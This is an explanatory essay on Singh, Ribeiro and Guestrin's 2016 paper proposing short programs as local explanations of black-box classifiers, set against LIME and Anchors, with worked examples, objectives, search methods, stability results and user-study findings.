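# "Programs as Black-Box Explanations" by Sameer Singh, Marco Ribeiro and Carlos Guestrin (2016)

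## LIME and the choice of a form for explanations

*Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016), by Sameer Singh, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Carlos Guestrin, is a four-page position paper in machine learning. It proposes using a computer program to explain a single prediction by a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The program must give the same answers as the classifier on inputs similar to the one being explained, and be short enough for a person to read. Singh was then at the University of California, Irvine, and Ribeiro and Guestrin were at the University of Washington.

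Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin presented the paper at Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, a one-day workshop at NIPS (2016), now NeurIPS, in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands organised the workshop. Most contributors presented posters, according to the list of papers in Nuit Blanche's *#NIPS2016* (2016). The list also includes an early version of Anchors, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin's method for explaining predictions with rules. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee gave one of the two best-paper talks, on work that led to SHAP, a method that scores each feature of an input by its average contribution to the prediction.

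A black-box model is one that people use only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Sometimes the owner keeps its workings secret. More often, they are too complex for anyone to follow. A random forest, for instance, takes a vote among many decision trees, sometimes a thousand. A model-agnostic explanation relies only on inputs and outputs, so the same method works for every model.

Such explanations are useful even when a classifier has a good accuracy score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier had relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On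 web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above chance.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a position paper for a workshop that June, argued against the obvious alternative of requiring models that people can read. Ribeiro and his colleagues doubted that any short set of rules could judge the sentiment of sentences accurately, because the vocabulary is huge and words interact, as in negation. A team that switches from one readable model to another may also have to retrain its users, and it cannot easily compare a model made of rules with one made of a tree. Explanations that are separate from the model avoid both problems. Ribeiro and his colleagues conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact account of a decision, and that a readable model may be preferable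 where it is just as accurate.

### How LIME works

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produced the newsgroup explanation, and "Programs as Black-Box Explanations" builds directly on it. LIME relies on the idea that a model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply around one input.

Suppose a neural network gives a positive rating to "This is not bad.", an example sentence from the June position paper. LIME explains the rating as follows.

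1. It describes the sentence in terms a person can read: a row of ones and zeros that marks, for each word, whether the word is there. The full sentence is (1, 1, 1, 1). The network itself may turn sentences into long strings of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but the explanation can still be about words.
2. It makes perturbations, which are randomly altered copies of the input. For text this means deleting words. LIME draws at random how many words to keep and then which ones. Without "not", the sentence becomes "This is bad.", or (1, 1, 0, 1).
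3. It gives every perturbation to the network and records the output.
4. It attaches a proximity weight to each perturbation, so that copies close to the original count for more.
5. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs. In the published version this is a sparse linear model, which assigns a number to each of a few words. Adding up the numbers for the words present gives an estimate of the network's output, and the user sees the numbers as a bar chart.

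For images the procedure is the same, except that LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote all this as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input and f is the black-box model, so f(x) is the probability the model gives to the class in question. Each candidate explanation g comes from the explanation family G, the set of forms an explanation may take. Each perturbation z has a proximity weight πₓ(z). L measures how badly g matches f on the perturbations, weighting each mismatch by πₓ(z), so a low L means high fidelity. Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, which rules out or discourages explanations too large to read. "Argmin" means the g for which the sum of L and Ω(g) is smallest, and that g is the explanation, ξ(x).

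The formula leaves most of its terms open. For sparse linear models the authors filled in L as a weighted sum of squared errors over all the perturbations:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros for z. The proximity weight is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance between the two inputs and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The penalty Ω is zero for an explanation with at most K words and infinite for anything longer. Finding the best K words is intractable, so LIME picks K of them with the lasso, a statistical method for selecting variables, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 perturbations, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took around ten minutes, because the time depends on how fast the model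 makes predictions.

LIME is now ten years old and still common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik, 2026) found it in 21 of 70 studies, second only to SHAP with 38. LIME's known weaknesses include instability, since two runs on the same input can give different explanations (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025, *Which LIME should I trust?*). On text, LIME also deletes words, which produces fragments that nobody would write, such as "This is not." *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier's outputs on such fragments are unreliable, especially where meaning depends on several words together.

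### What a linear explanation leaves out

The sentence "This is not bad." shows a limit of linear explanations that better perturbations would not remove. An LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word after another, rated the sentence positive, and LIME's explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad". Yet only the two words together cause the positive prediction, as Ribeiro and colleagues themselves pointed out. A linear model cannot express this interaction and can only divide the credit between the words.

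Suppose a network outputs 1 when "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise. Ignoring "This" and "is", and counting all four combinations of "not" and "bad" equally, the best-fitting linear model of the form above gives each word a weight of one third. It estimates two thirds for the full sentence, where the network outputs 1, and one third for "This is bad.", where the network outputs 0. Giving the original sentence a larger proximity weight pushes both word weights towards one half, which improves the first estimate but worsens the second. No pair of weights fits all four cases, but a rule that predicts positive only if "not" and "bad" both occur does.

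So a user who trusts the bar chart will conclude that "bad" pushes this network towards a positive rating, and will guess wrong about "This is bad." LIME has the network's outputs on all the perturbations, so it can compute the fidelity of its explanation and show it to the user. This can warn the user that the chart is unreliable, but the user still won't know what the network is doing.

The tests in the LIME paper would not have revealed this. The researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and kept the models simple enough that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of these words, which is good evidence that it finds the right words, even in decision trees, where words interact. But the score does not measure whether the explanation describes the interaction correctly.

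### Other families, other readers

Nothing in the objective requires G to be the set of linear models. Researchers who build readable models had several other forms to hand by 2016:

- A decision tree asks a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next question, and ends in a prediction.
- A decision list is a chain of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits decides.
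- A decision set is a collection of if-then rules without an order, so that a reader can take each one by itself.

Singh and colleagues borrow a medical example in which one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. If this rule comes first in a decision list, every later rule, such as one that predicts depression, applies only to patients who don't meet the lung cancer rule's conditions. In a decision set, the depression rule has the same meaning wherever it appears.

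Any of these forms can represent the joint effect of "not" and "bad", but they are bad at adding up many small effects, which linear models do well. If twenty words each change a prediction slightly, a linear model needs twenty numbers, while a tree needs a great many branches. Singh and colleagues conclude that no single family strikes the right balance between what an explanation can express and how easily people understand it. They call this "clear", but also admit that hardly anyone had studied the balance properly, and name one comparison of tables, trees and rules as the exception.

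The June position paper had already argued this point from the reader's perspective. One person wants to know which part of an image supports a prediction. Another, who is debugging the model, also needs the evidence against it, and a third wants to know what would have happened if some feature had been different. The reader's training matters too. A statistician may be able to read a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while most people find a few weighted features easier. Even within one form, tolerance for length varies enormously. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. A model that is readable by design comes with one form of explanation, usually at one level of detail, whereas someone who explains a black box from outside can change the form without changing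 the model.

They therefore suggested fitting explanations from several families at once and keeping the one with the highest fidelity. The idea is attractive but does not quite follow from the argument about readers, since the most faithful explanation may be a tree when the person who needs it is comfortable only with weights. The objective is also a problem, because Ω might count the levels of a tree or the non-zero weights of a linear model, and nobody had said how many levels are as hard to read as ten weights. Without a way to compare them, one family can have the highest fidelity simply because its size limit was more generous.

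In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that linear explanations "work quite well" for the models they had tried, so they left the choice among families of explanations for future work. They added that it would be interesting to compare the families with real users. Linear models are still the usual choice. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists LIME and fourteen variants, including its own, and ten of the fifteen fit some kind of linear model.

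"Programs as Black-Box Explanations" addresses this gap, though it slightly overstates it when it says that existing model-agnostic approaches "have focused only on (sparse) linear models". The June paper cites Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996, as an example of the model-agnostic approach. But those trees approximated the whole network. For explanations of single predictions in the manner of LIME, the three researchers had worked out only the sparse linear model. In November they proposed letting G be a small programming language. Linear models, trees, lists and sets can all be written in it, alone or in combination, so nobody has to choose a family beforehand, and a single measure of program length can serve as the penalty for all of them.

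## How a short program is written and found

Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin give several reasons for choosing programs. Programming languages are designed to describe complicated behaviour briefly, and a growing number of people can read them. One program can also combine several forms, such as a decision tree with a small linear model at the end of one branch. The length can vary with the reader, so a beginner can get a short program that only approximates the model and an expert can get a longer, more accurate one.

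Singh and colleagues also hope that software-analysis tools could examine the explanations to help assess the complexity, security or privacy of the underlying system. They liken the idea to decompiling, which turns a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison overstates how closely an explanation matches the model. A decompiler tries to recover code that behaves like the original on every input, whereas a program explanation only has to imitate the model near one input, and may be wrong even there. Even if an analysis proved that an explanation never uses a person's race, the model might still use it.

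### The language

The language in the paper has the constants True and False, the operators "and", "or" and "not", yes/no features such as Smoker, numerical features such as Age, numbers, addition, subtraction, multiplication, and if-then-else. The examples also use comparisons such as Age>=50, which are missing from the paper's list. The programs are written in a slightly compressed form of Python's notation.

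The language has no loops, recursion or variables, and Singh and colleagues admit that it is not a complete programming language. This fits poorly with one of the paper's main arguments, that programs can represent any Turing-complete behaviour, meaning anything a computer can compute. A program in this language can test whether a review contains "not" and "bad", but it cannot check which comes first unless somebody has supplied the order as a feature. The restriction matters less when the features are a fixed list of yes/no facts, because "and", "or" and "not" can then express every yes/no function of them, limited only by the length of the program.

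A decision tree becomes a set of nested conditions. Here is a small invented tree for flagging patients at risk:

```
if Smoker:
    if Age >= 50: True
    else: RespIllness
else: False
```

The third line returns True if the patient has a respiratory illness. Since the answer is always True or False, the tree can be shortened to `Smoker and (Age >= 50 or RespIllness)`.

Decision lists need almost no translation because people usually write them as code already, with an "if", then a series of "elif" lines (Python's "else if"), then a final "else". A decision set becomes a series of separate "if" lines. In the medical decision set that Singh and colleagues print, a patient may satisfy two rules with different diagnoses, or no rule, and the code doesn't specify what happens in either case.

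A linear model becomes a program that compares a sum with a threshold, and a logical expression can sometimes replace that comparison. Suppose A, B and C are yes/no features, counted as 1 or 0, and the model predicts "yes" when 2A + B + C − 1.5 > 0. If A is 1, the left side is at least 0.5, so the answer is yes whatever B and C are. If A is 0, the left side is 0.5 when B and C are both 1, and at most −0.5 otherwise. So the model is equivalent to `A or (B and C)`, which most people would find easier to read. The paper contains a similar pair of programs.

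The shorter version doesn't show how close each answer is to changing. The sum is 2.5 with all three features present and 0.5 with A alone, so a small change to the weights could reverse the second answer but not the first. The shortening also works badly when many features matter equally. "At least three of these five" is a simple sum, but a version written with "and" and "or" has to cover ten different combinations of three.

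### What the search is looking for

The objective is LIME's, with a set of programs P in place of the explanation family G:

p̂ = argmin over p ∈ P of [ L(f, p, Z, Πₓ) + Ω(p) ]

Z is the set of perturbations, and Πₓ holds their proximity weights. Here the black-box model f outputs 1 or 0, whereas LIME used a probability. If deleting a feature lowers the model's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the output that the program is meant to match is still 1.

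The prototype bases the complexity penalty Ω on the number of nodes in a program's expression tree. Every operator, feature and constant is one node, so `A or (B and C)` has five. Ω is zero for programs with fewer than eight nodes and infinite for the rest.

With a limit of seven nodes, a program built from operators that each join two parts can hold at most four features and constants in total. The invented tree above has seven nodes in its one-line form, if a comparison counts as an operator, but its nested form has nine, which is too many. `A + B + C > 1.5` also has seven, so the prototype can add up at most three features. The language can express larger linear models, but they exceed the prototype's limit.

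Programs below the limit all get a penalty of zero, so the objective doesn't favor shorter ones. For example, `(A or B) and (A or C)` always gives the same answer as `A or (B and C)` and gets the same penalty, even though it has two more nodes.

The loss L is the negative of a weighted F1 score. F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of the program's "yes" answers for which the model also answers "yes", and recall is the share of the model's "yes" answers that the program reproduces:

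F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. Singh and colleagues do not write out the weighted version, but presumably each perturbation counts in proportion to its proximity weight.

F1 penalizes some trivial programs but not others. If the model outputs "yes" for only 5% of the perturbations, the program `False` agrees with it 95% of the time, but its F1 is zero because it never outputs "yes". If the model outputs "yes" for 95% of the perturbations, the program `True` has an F1 of 0.97 even though it explains nothing. Most inputs close to a given one may well share its prediction, so the choice of which class counts as "yes" matters a good deal, and the paper doesn't specify it.

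### Simulated annealing, step by step

LIME can fit the weights of a linear model by least squares, but programs can't be fitted this way. Changing one "and" to "or" can alter the output on many perturbations at once, and there is no gradient to guide the search for a better program. Several methods of program induction existed in 2016, including genetic programming, which evolves programs through mutation and selection. Singh and colleagues could not find an existing tool that worked with an arbitrary loss function, so they built their own search using simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s modelled on the slow cooling of metal.

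At each step, the search randomly grows the current program's expression tree, shrinks it or replaces a node, always keeping the program valid. Standard simulated annealing always accepts a change that lowers the loss. It accepts a change that raises the loss by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls as the search goes on. Accepting some changes that raise the loss lets the search leave a program that no single change can improve but two changes could.

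Singh and colleagues name the method but not the acceptance rule, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose the model computes `A or (B and C)`, the perturbations are the eight combinations of the three features with equal weights, and the current program is `A or B`. The program outputs "yes" for six combinations, five of them correctly, so its precision is 5/6. It misses none of the model's five "yes" outputs, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.91. Singh and colleagues used a logarithmic cooling schedule. If the temperature is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps and is 0.1 after 100 steps, it reaches 0.05 only after 10,000.

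| Change | New program | F1 | Chance of acceptance after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | `A or (B and C)` | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Shrink | `A` | 0.89 | 82% | 67% |
| Replace | `A and B` | 0.57 | 3% | 0.1% |

Even after 10,000 steps, this search would still accept the slightly worse program `A` two out of three times it was proposed. Because the cooling is so slow, it makes sense to record the best program found so far. The paper does not give the starting temperature, the number of steps or the number of perturbations.

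Annealing may be unnecessary for some problems of this size. With twenty yes/no features, there are about 6.4 million ways to join four of them (repeats allowed) with "and" and "or", few enough for a computer to try them all. Allowing "not" and numerical thresholds would add many more.

### Two datasets, one case from each

Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on two public datasets, adult and hospital readmission. In adult, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, type of work and marital status. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression (a linear model for yes/no outcomes). For one case, they showed a program for each classifier's prediction.

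All three classifiers correctly classified the person from the adult dataset. The decision tree's program was the most compact, and Singh and colleagues marked on their drawing of the tree that education made no real difference for this person. A program explanation is useful here because it is fitted to the tree's outputs and can leave out a test that doesn't affect the answer, whereas a printout of the tree's path would include every test.

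Of the classifiers trained on the hospital data, only the decision tree predicted the displayed case correctly. The program explaining the tree was almost right, in the paper's words, "except that it assumes the patient is alive". It left out a condition that the tree used.

The paper does not say why the program omits the condition. The condition may not have fit within seven nodes, or it may have mattered in too few perturbations. Omitting it would barely affect the loss. If the omission made 2% of the program's "yes" answers wrong and caused no other errors, F1 would still be 0.99. The size of the error worries me less than how it came to light.

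Singh and colleagues could spot the mistake because they could see the whole tree. Nobody can check a program for a random forest that way. They write that the forests' programs are more complicated but "still make sense". This is a judgement about plausibility, and a program with an unstated assumption that the patient is alive would also make sense.

The paper reports no fidelity scores, although the search computes F1 for every program it considers. It includes no user study and no comparison with LIME or with a small decision tree fitted to the same perturbations. Two hand-picked cases show that the prototype runs and can produce short programs that look reasonable, but not how often it succeeds.

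The case for readability rests largely on programs that Singh and colleagues translated by hand from trees, lists and linear models, as their captions state. The decision list chooses between lung cancer, depression and diabetes, whereas the prototype can only answer yes or no. By the counting used above, the list has 35 nodes, five times the prototype's maximum of seven. Its first condition alone, a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, reaches that maximum. The search therefore could not have found the rich programs that the paper displays, and those it does find are too small to show much of the language's richness.

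### Different runs, different explanations

Rerunning the search may also produce a different program, because it is fitted to random perturbations. Singh and colleagues do not report repeated runs, but researchers have studied this problem closely in LIME, which also draws its perturbations at random.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 perturbations and selected five features, and only three features appeared consistently. They also tested LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. Here they measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share three features score 0.43. For the two patients tested, LIME's average scores were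 between 0.17 and 0.37, and even the most important feature matched only about a third of the time.

LIME is sometimes more consistent than this. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found that its choice of features varied on artificial data but hardly at all on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. On photographs, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.889 across ten runs, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the top ten image segments. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested a single classifier of scanned documents and found that the average rank correlation between runs was 0.432 when they divided the page with a standard method for segmenting photographs and 0.975 when they used a plain four-by-four grid. Using more perturbations or fewer segments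 also improved consistency.

Part of the trouble comes from the proximity weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated in *GLIME* that, under LIME's default setting for images, a copy of a 20-segment picture with half the segments hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a copy with one hidden gets only about 10⁻⁷. Almost every perturbation therefore has practically no influence on the fit, which is dominated by a term meant to keep the linear weights small. They instead draw perturbations near the original and weight them equally. Explanations were stable with 200 to 400 of these, whereas LIME's Jaccard index was still around 0.4 with more than 2,000.

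Another method, by Zhou and colleagues, tests whether each feature it selects would probably be selected again with a fresh set of perturbations, and generates more perturbations if not. This raised agreement on the sepsis network to between 0.78 and 1.0, but required up to 100,000 perturbations per explanation. It is hard to tell which of the many fixes is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many papers compared their method only with the original LIME.

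Explanations made of logical conditions have the same problem. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that decision trees trained in the usual way, one split at a time, can be unstable. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports that the rule method Anchors produced about seven different rules on average for the same unchanged COMPAS record. Another method, LORE, fits a decision tree to artificial neighbours of the input and reads a rule from the tree. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which introduced LORE, reports average Jaccard scores of 0.69 to 0.87 for the features in LORE's rules over ten runs on neural networks and support vector machines, compared with 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors.

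There are two reasons to expect programs to be at least as vulnerable. Annealing adds a second source of randomness, so two searches over the same perturbations can end at different programs. Programs also change in discrete steps, so a slightly different sample that might only move a linear weight from 0.30 to 0.28 can change an "and" to an "or" in a program. But two programs that look different may be equivalent, like the two versions of `A or (B and C)`, so a fair test of stability would compare their outputs as well as their text.

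Drawing more perturbations, or drawing them closer to the input, should help with programs as it does with LIME. Zhou and colleagues' test is harder to apply to programs because it suits methods that add or remove one variable at a time, and annealing rewrites programs more freely. Rare conditions would still be difficult to detect. If a condition matters in one perturbation out of a thousand, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such case, which leaves the search with no evidence of the condition. An explanation could therefore include "the patient is alive" in one run and omit it in the next.

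## Anchors: rules that state where they apply

Anchors and program explanations appeared together in 2016. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin posted the first anchors paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), on 17 November, five days before the programs paper, and both were on the programme of the same December workshop. They called the method aLIME, for "anchor LIME". The longer version, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), followed at the AAAI conference.

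On 18 November 2016, between the two postings, Ribeiro and colleagues gave a talk whose slides fit LIME, anchors and programs into one template, where anchors appear as "prediction invariance".

| | What the search covers | What makes an explanation good | What makes it readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A family such as linear models or shallow trees | It matches the model near the input | It is simple |
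| Prediction invariance | Sets of conditions on single features | All inputs that meet the conditions get the same prediction | There are few conditions |
| Programs | All possible programs | It behaves like the model on similar inputs | It is short |

According to the slides, linear explanations give a "general idea" but are not precise. A list of weights doesn't show a user what can change without affecting the prediction. Anchors do show this, but their form is very restricted. Programs are meant to imitate the model, as LIME's explanations are, but without the restriction on form.

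### What counts as an anchor

An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for the input and under which the model almost always gives the same prediction. For "This movie is not bad.", the anchor is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the prediction is "positive". If either word is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

Let x be the input, f the model and D the distribution from which the method draws perturbations z. A rule A is a set of conditions joined by "and", and A(z) = 1 if z meets all of them. Its precision and coverage are:

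prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1 )

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 )

A rule A is an anchor for an input x if A(x) = 1 and its precision, prec(A), is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Unlike LIME, the method has no proximity weights, so the distribution D alone determines which inputs matter.

D depends on the type of data. For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech, which avoids the fragments that LIME produces by deleting words. For tables, it takes another record from the dataset and gives the features named in the rule their original values. For images, it keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the rest with a different image.

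Some anchors make a model's odd behaviour easy to see. One system for answering questions about pictures answered "banana" when asked what a moustache was made of. The anchor for that answer was the word "What". For that picture, about 95% of questions containing "What" got the same answer. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, one anchor included the conditions "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

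A stricter kind of explanation allows no exceptions. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), one example classifier admits every applicant with work experience and good grades, whatever their other features. Shih and his co-authors call a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision a prime-implicant explanation, and describe an anchor as its probabilistic extension. Their method first converts the classifier into a decision diagram, so it needs access to the inside of the model, whereas Anchors gives up certainty to work on black boxes.

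### From the shortest rule to the broadest

Many rules may be precise enough, including the useless one that lists every feature of x. The 2016 paper chose the shortest:

minimise |A| subject to prec(A) ≥ 1 − ε

Here |A| is the number of conditions, and ε was 0.05 in most of the experiments. The 2018 paper chose the rule with the largest coverage instead:

maximise cov(A) subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

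The outer probability is there because nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly for an arbitrary model. The method estimates the precision from samples, with a small risk, δ, of being wrong. The 2016 search also relied on samples, although its objective doesn't show this.

Shorter rules usually apply to more cases, but not always. Suppose a large capital gain alone guarantees the prediction "high income" but applies to 1% of people, while being married and working long hours also guarantees it and applies to 10%. For a person who fits both rules, the 2016 objective selects the shorter rule and the 2018 objective selects the one that covers more people.

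### How the search works

The 2016 version added one condition at a time and never reconsidered a choice. The 2018 version keeps several rules in play, a technique known as beam search:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition that is true of x, in every possible way. Drop any extension whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor found so far, because adding further conditions can only reduce it.
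3. Estimate which of the remaining candidates have the highest precision, and keep the best ten.
4. Check whether any of the ten is precise enough to be an anchor. If the samples leave this open, draw more until they settle it. Record the anchor with the largest coverage.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates remain.

Step 3 uses most of the model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a slot machine. To play it, the method draws a perturbation that satisfies the rule, gives it to the model and records whether the prediction stays the same.

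An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, selects which rules to sample. It keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To pick a single rule, it repeatedly samples the one with the highest average precision so far and whichever other rule has the highest upper limit, so clearly bad rules get few samples. It stops when the second rule's upper limit exceeds the first rule's lower limit by no more than a tolerance of 0.1. The version that picks ten rules works on the same principle.

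The 2016 search computed its confidence limits with Hoeffding's inequality, while KL-LUCB uses limits that are much tighter when precision is close to 1. Suppose every sample for a single rule has kept the original prediction. Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 samples for 95% confidence that the rule's precision is at least 0.95, while the tighter limit requires 59. The real search needs more samples because it compares many rules. Explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

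### The same perturbations, two different choices

Suppose a model outputs "yes" for an input and for 60 of 100 equally weighted perturbations. Rule A holds for the input and for 30 of the perturbations, and the model outputs "yes" for 29 of those 30. To compare A with the program `True`, we can treat A as a program that outputs "no" whenever its condition fails.

| | Precision | Coverage as a rule | F1 as a program | Agreement with the model on all 100 |
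|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 68 |
| `True` | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 60 |

The anchor objective rejects `True`, the empty rule, and selects A if further samples confirm A's precision. The objective Singh and colleagues used for programs ranks `True` above A.

A loses partly because the score is F1. If the score counted agreements, A would win by 68 to 60. But A is wrong on 32 perturbations as a program and on only one as an anchor. In the other 31, its condition fails and the model still outputs "yes". These are errors for a program because it has to answer for every input, but an anchor makes no prediction when its condition fails.

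Programs benefit from this requirement when the model produces the same output for several reasons. Suppose rule B holds for 30 other perturbations, and the model outputs "yes" for 28 of them. The program `A or B` then has a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.95. An anchor cannot contain "or", and all its conditions must hold for the original input, so it would describe A and omit B.

Singh and colleagues draw one set of perturbations and fit a program to the model's predictions on it. The anchor search can draw more perturbations that satisfy a particular rule, so it can test a promising rule closely even if few random perturbations would meet its conditions.

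### Simulated and real users

Unlike the programs paper, both anchors papers report measurements. The 2016 anchors paper used the same two datasets, adult and hospital readmission, with a classifier made of 400 trees. To compare anchors with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a LIME explanation applied to every case within a certain distance of the original, and they varied that distance. Anchors had higher precision than LIME explanations at every level of coverage. Two well-chosen anchors covered 65% of the adult cases and 81% of the hospital cases. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the models behaved simply on much of this data, which favours rules.

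The 2018 simulations used three datasets (income, recidivism and loans) and three types of model. Anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7%. A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every case was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. The researchers then used the test data to find a confidence threshold at which LIME's precision matched that of anchors, which gave LIME an unrealistic advantage. At that threshold, LIME had larger coverage in five of the nine comparisons and smaller coverage in the other four. The five included all three comparisons on income, where LIME covered about twice as many cases as anchors.

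A single anchor often covers few cases, averaging 4.8% for the tree-based recidivism model. Showing users ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible raised coverage to about half the cases.

The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and could answer "I don't know". Coverage here means the share of cases on which they made a prediction, and precision means the share of those predictions that were right.

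| Task and explanations seen | Precision (%), LIME / anchors | Coverage (%), LIME / anchors | Seconds per prediction, LIME / anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3 / 100.0 | 89.2 / 43.1 | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9 / 87.4 | 78.5 / 62.3 | 37.8 / 10.5 |
| Recidivism, one | 98.1 / 97.8 | 55.4 / 24.6 | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Recidivism, two | 72.9 / 95.8 | 63.1 / 45.4 | 24.4 / 19.2 |
| Questions about first picture, one | 57.5 / 93.0 | 71.5 / 31.9 | 8.6 / 5.4 |
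| Questions about second picture, one | 76.3 / 98.9 | 54.2 / 27.3 | 11.1 / 3.7 |

Anchors made users faster in every row and usually much more precise. On the first picture, LIME users were less precise than people with no explanation, whose precision was 61.5%. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

But LIME had slightly higher precision in two rows, and larger coverage in all six. Precision multiplied by coverage is roughly the share of cases users got right, and by that measure LIME users did better in every row. After one explanation on income, they were right on about 61 cases in 100 and wrong on 28, while anchor users were right on 43 and wrong on none. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong prediction would do serious harm. After one explanation on recidivism, though, LIME users answered more than twice as many cases at the same precision, so anchors' only advantage there was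 speed.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) later required students to predict the model's output for every case, without the option of not answering, partly so that the test would not favor explanations that apply to very few cases. On the income data, LIME improved accuracy by 11.25 percentage points and anchors by 5.01, though the improvement from anchors was not statistically significant. On film reviews, neither method had a clear effect. The margins of error were almost nine points, so the study doesn't establish that LIME beats anchors, but it suggests that much of anchors' advantage in 2018 came from users knowing when not to answer.

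In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet", and users had to predict the output for an altered review that replaced the word with "teary". The rule no longer applied, so it gave them no basis for a prediction.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the comparison with a simulated user, a trained model, in place of the students and got the same ranking. After training on 1,000 examples, the simulated user correctly predicted all outputs with LIME's explanations and 93.7% of them with anchors.

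### Long rules, conflicting rules and strange perturbations

When a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary, almost any change can reverse it, so the anchor has to include nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom the model put in the higher income group with a probability of just 0.57. His anchor has nine conditions, each on a different one of his twelve features, and would apply to hardly anyone else. They concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

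An anchor can also be too short. Its precision threshold allows a few exceptions, so the rule may omit a condition that rarely matters, as the program in the hospital example did.

Two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reran the 2018 experimental set-ups with four types of model on three datasets, and found conflicts in all twelve combinations. Among pairs of anchors with different predictions, between 0.25% and 9.38% could apply to the same input. On the income data, there were more than 2,500 such pairs for each model. Siala and colleagues counted a conflict whenever an input matching both rules was logically possible, even if no real person matched both, so users would probably meet fewer conflicts than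 these numbers suggest.

Anchors share LIME's problem with unrealistic perturbations. The composite pictures do not look like photographs, and a record with borrowed values can combine "husband" with "female". For text, the released software does not follow the published method. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that by default it replaces words with the placeholder "UNK", which can produce the kind of meaningless sentence that the 2018 method was meant to avoid. It also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, which was the objective in the 2016 paper.

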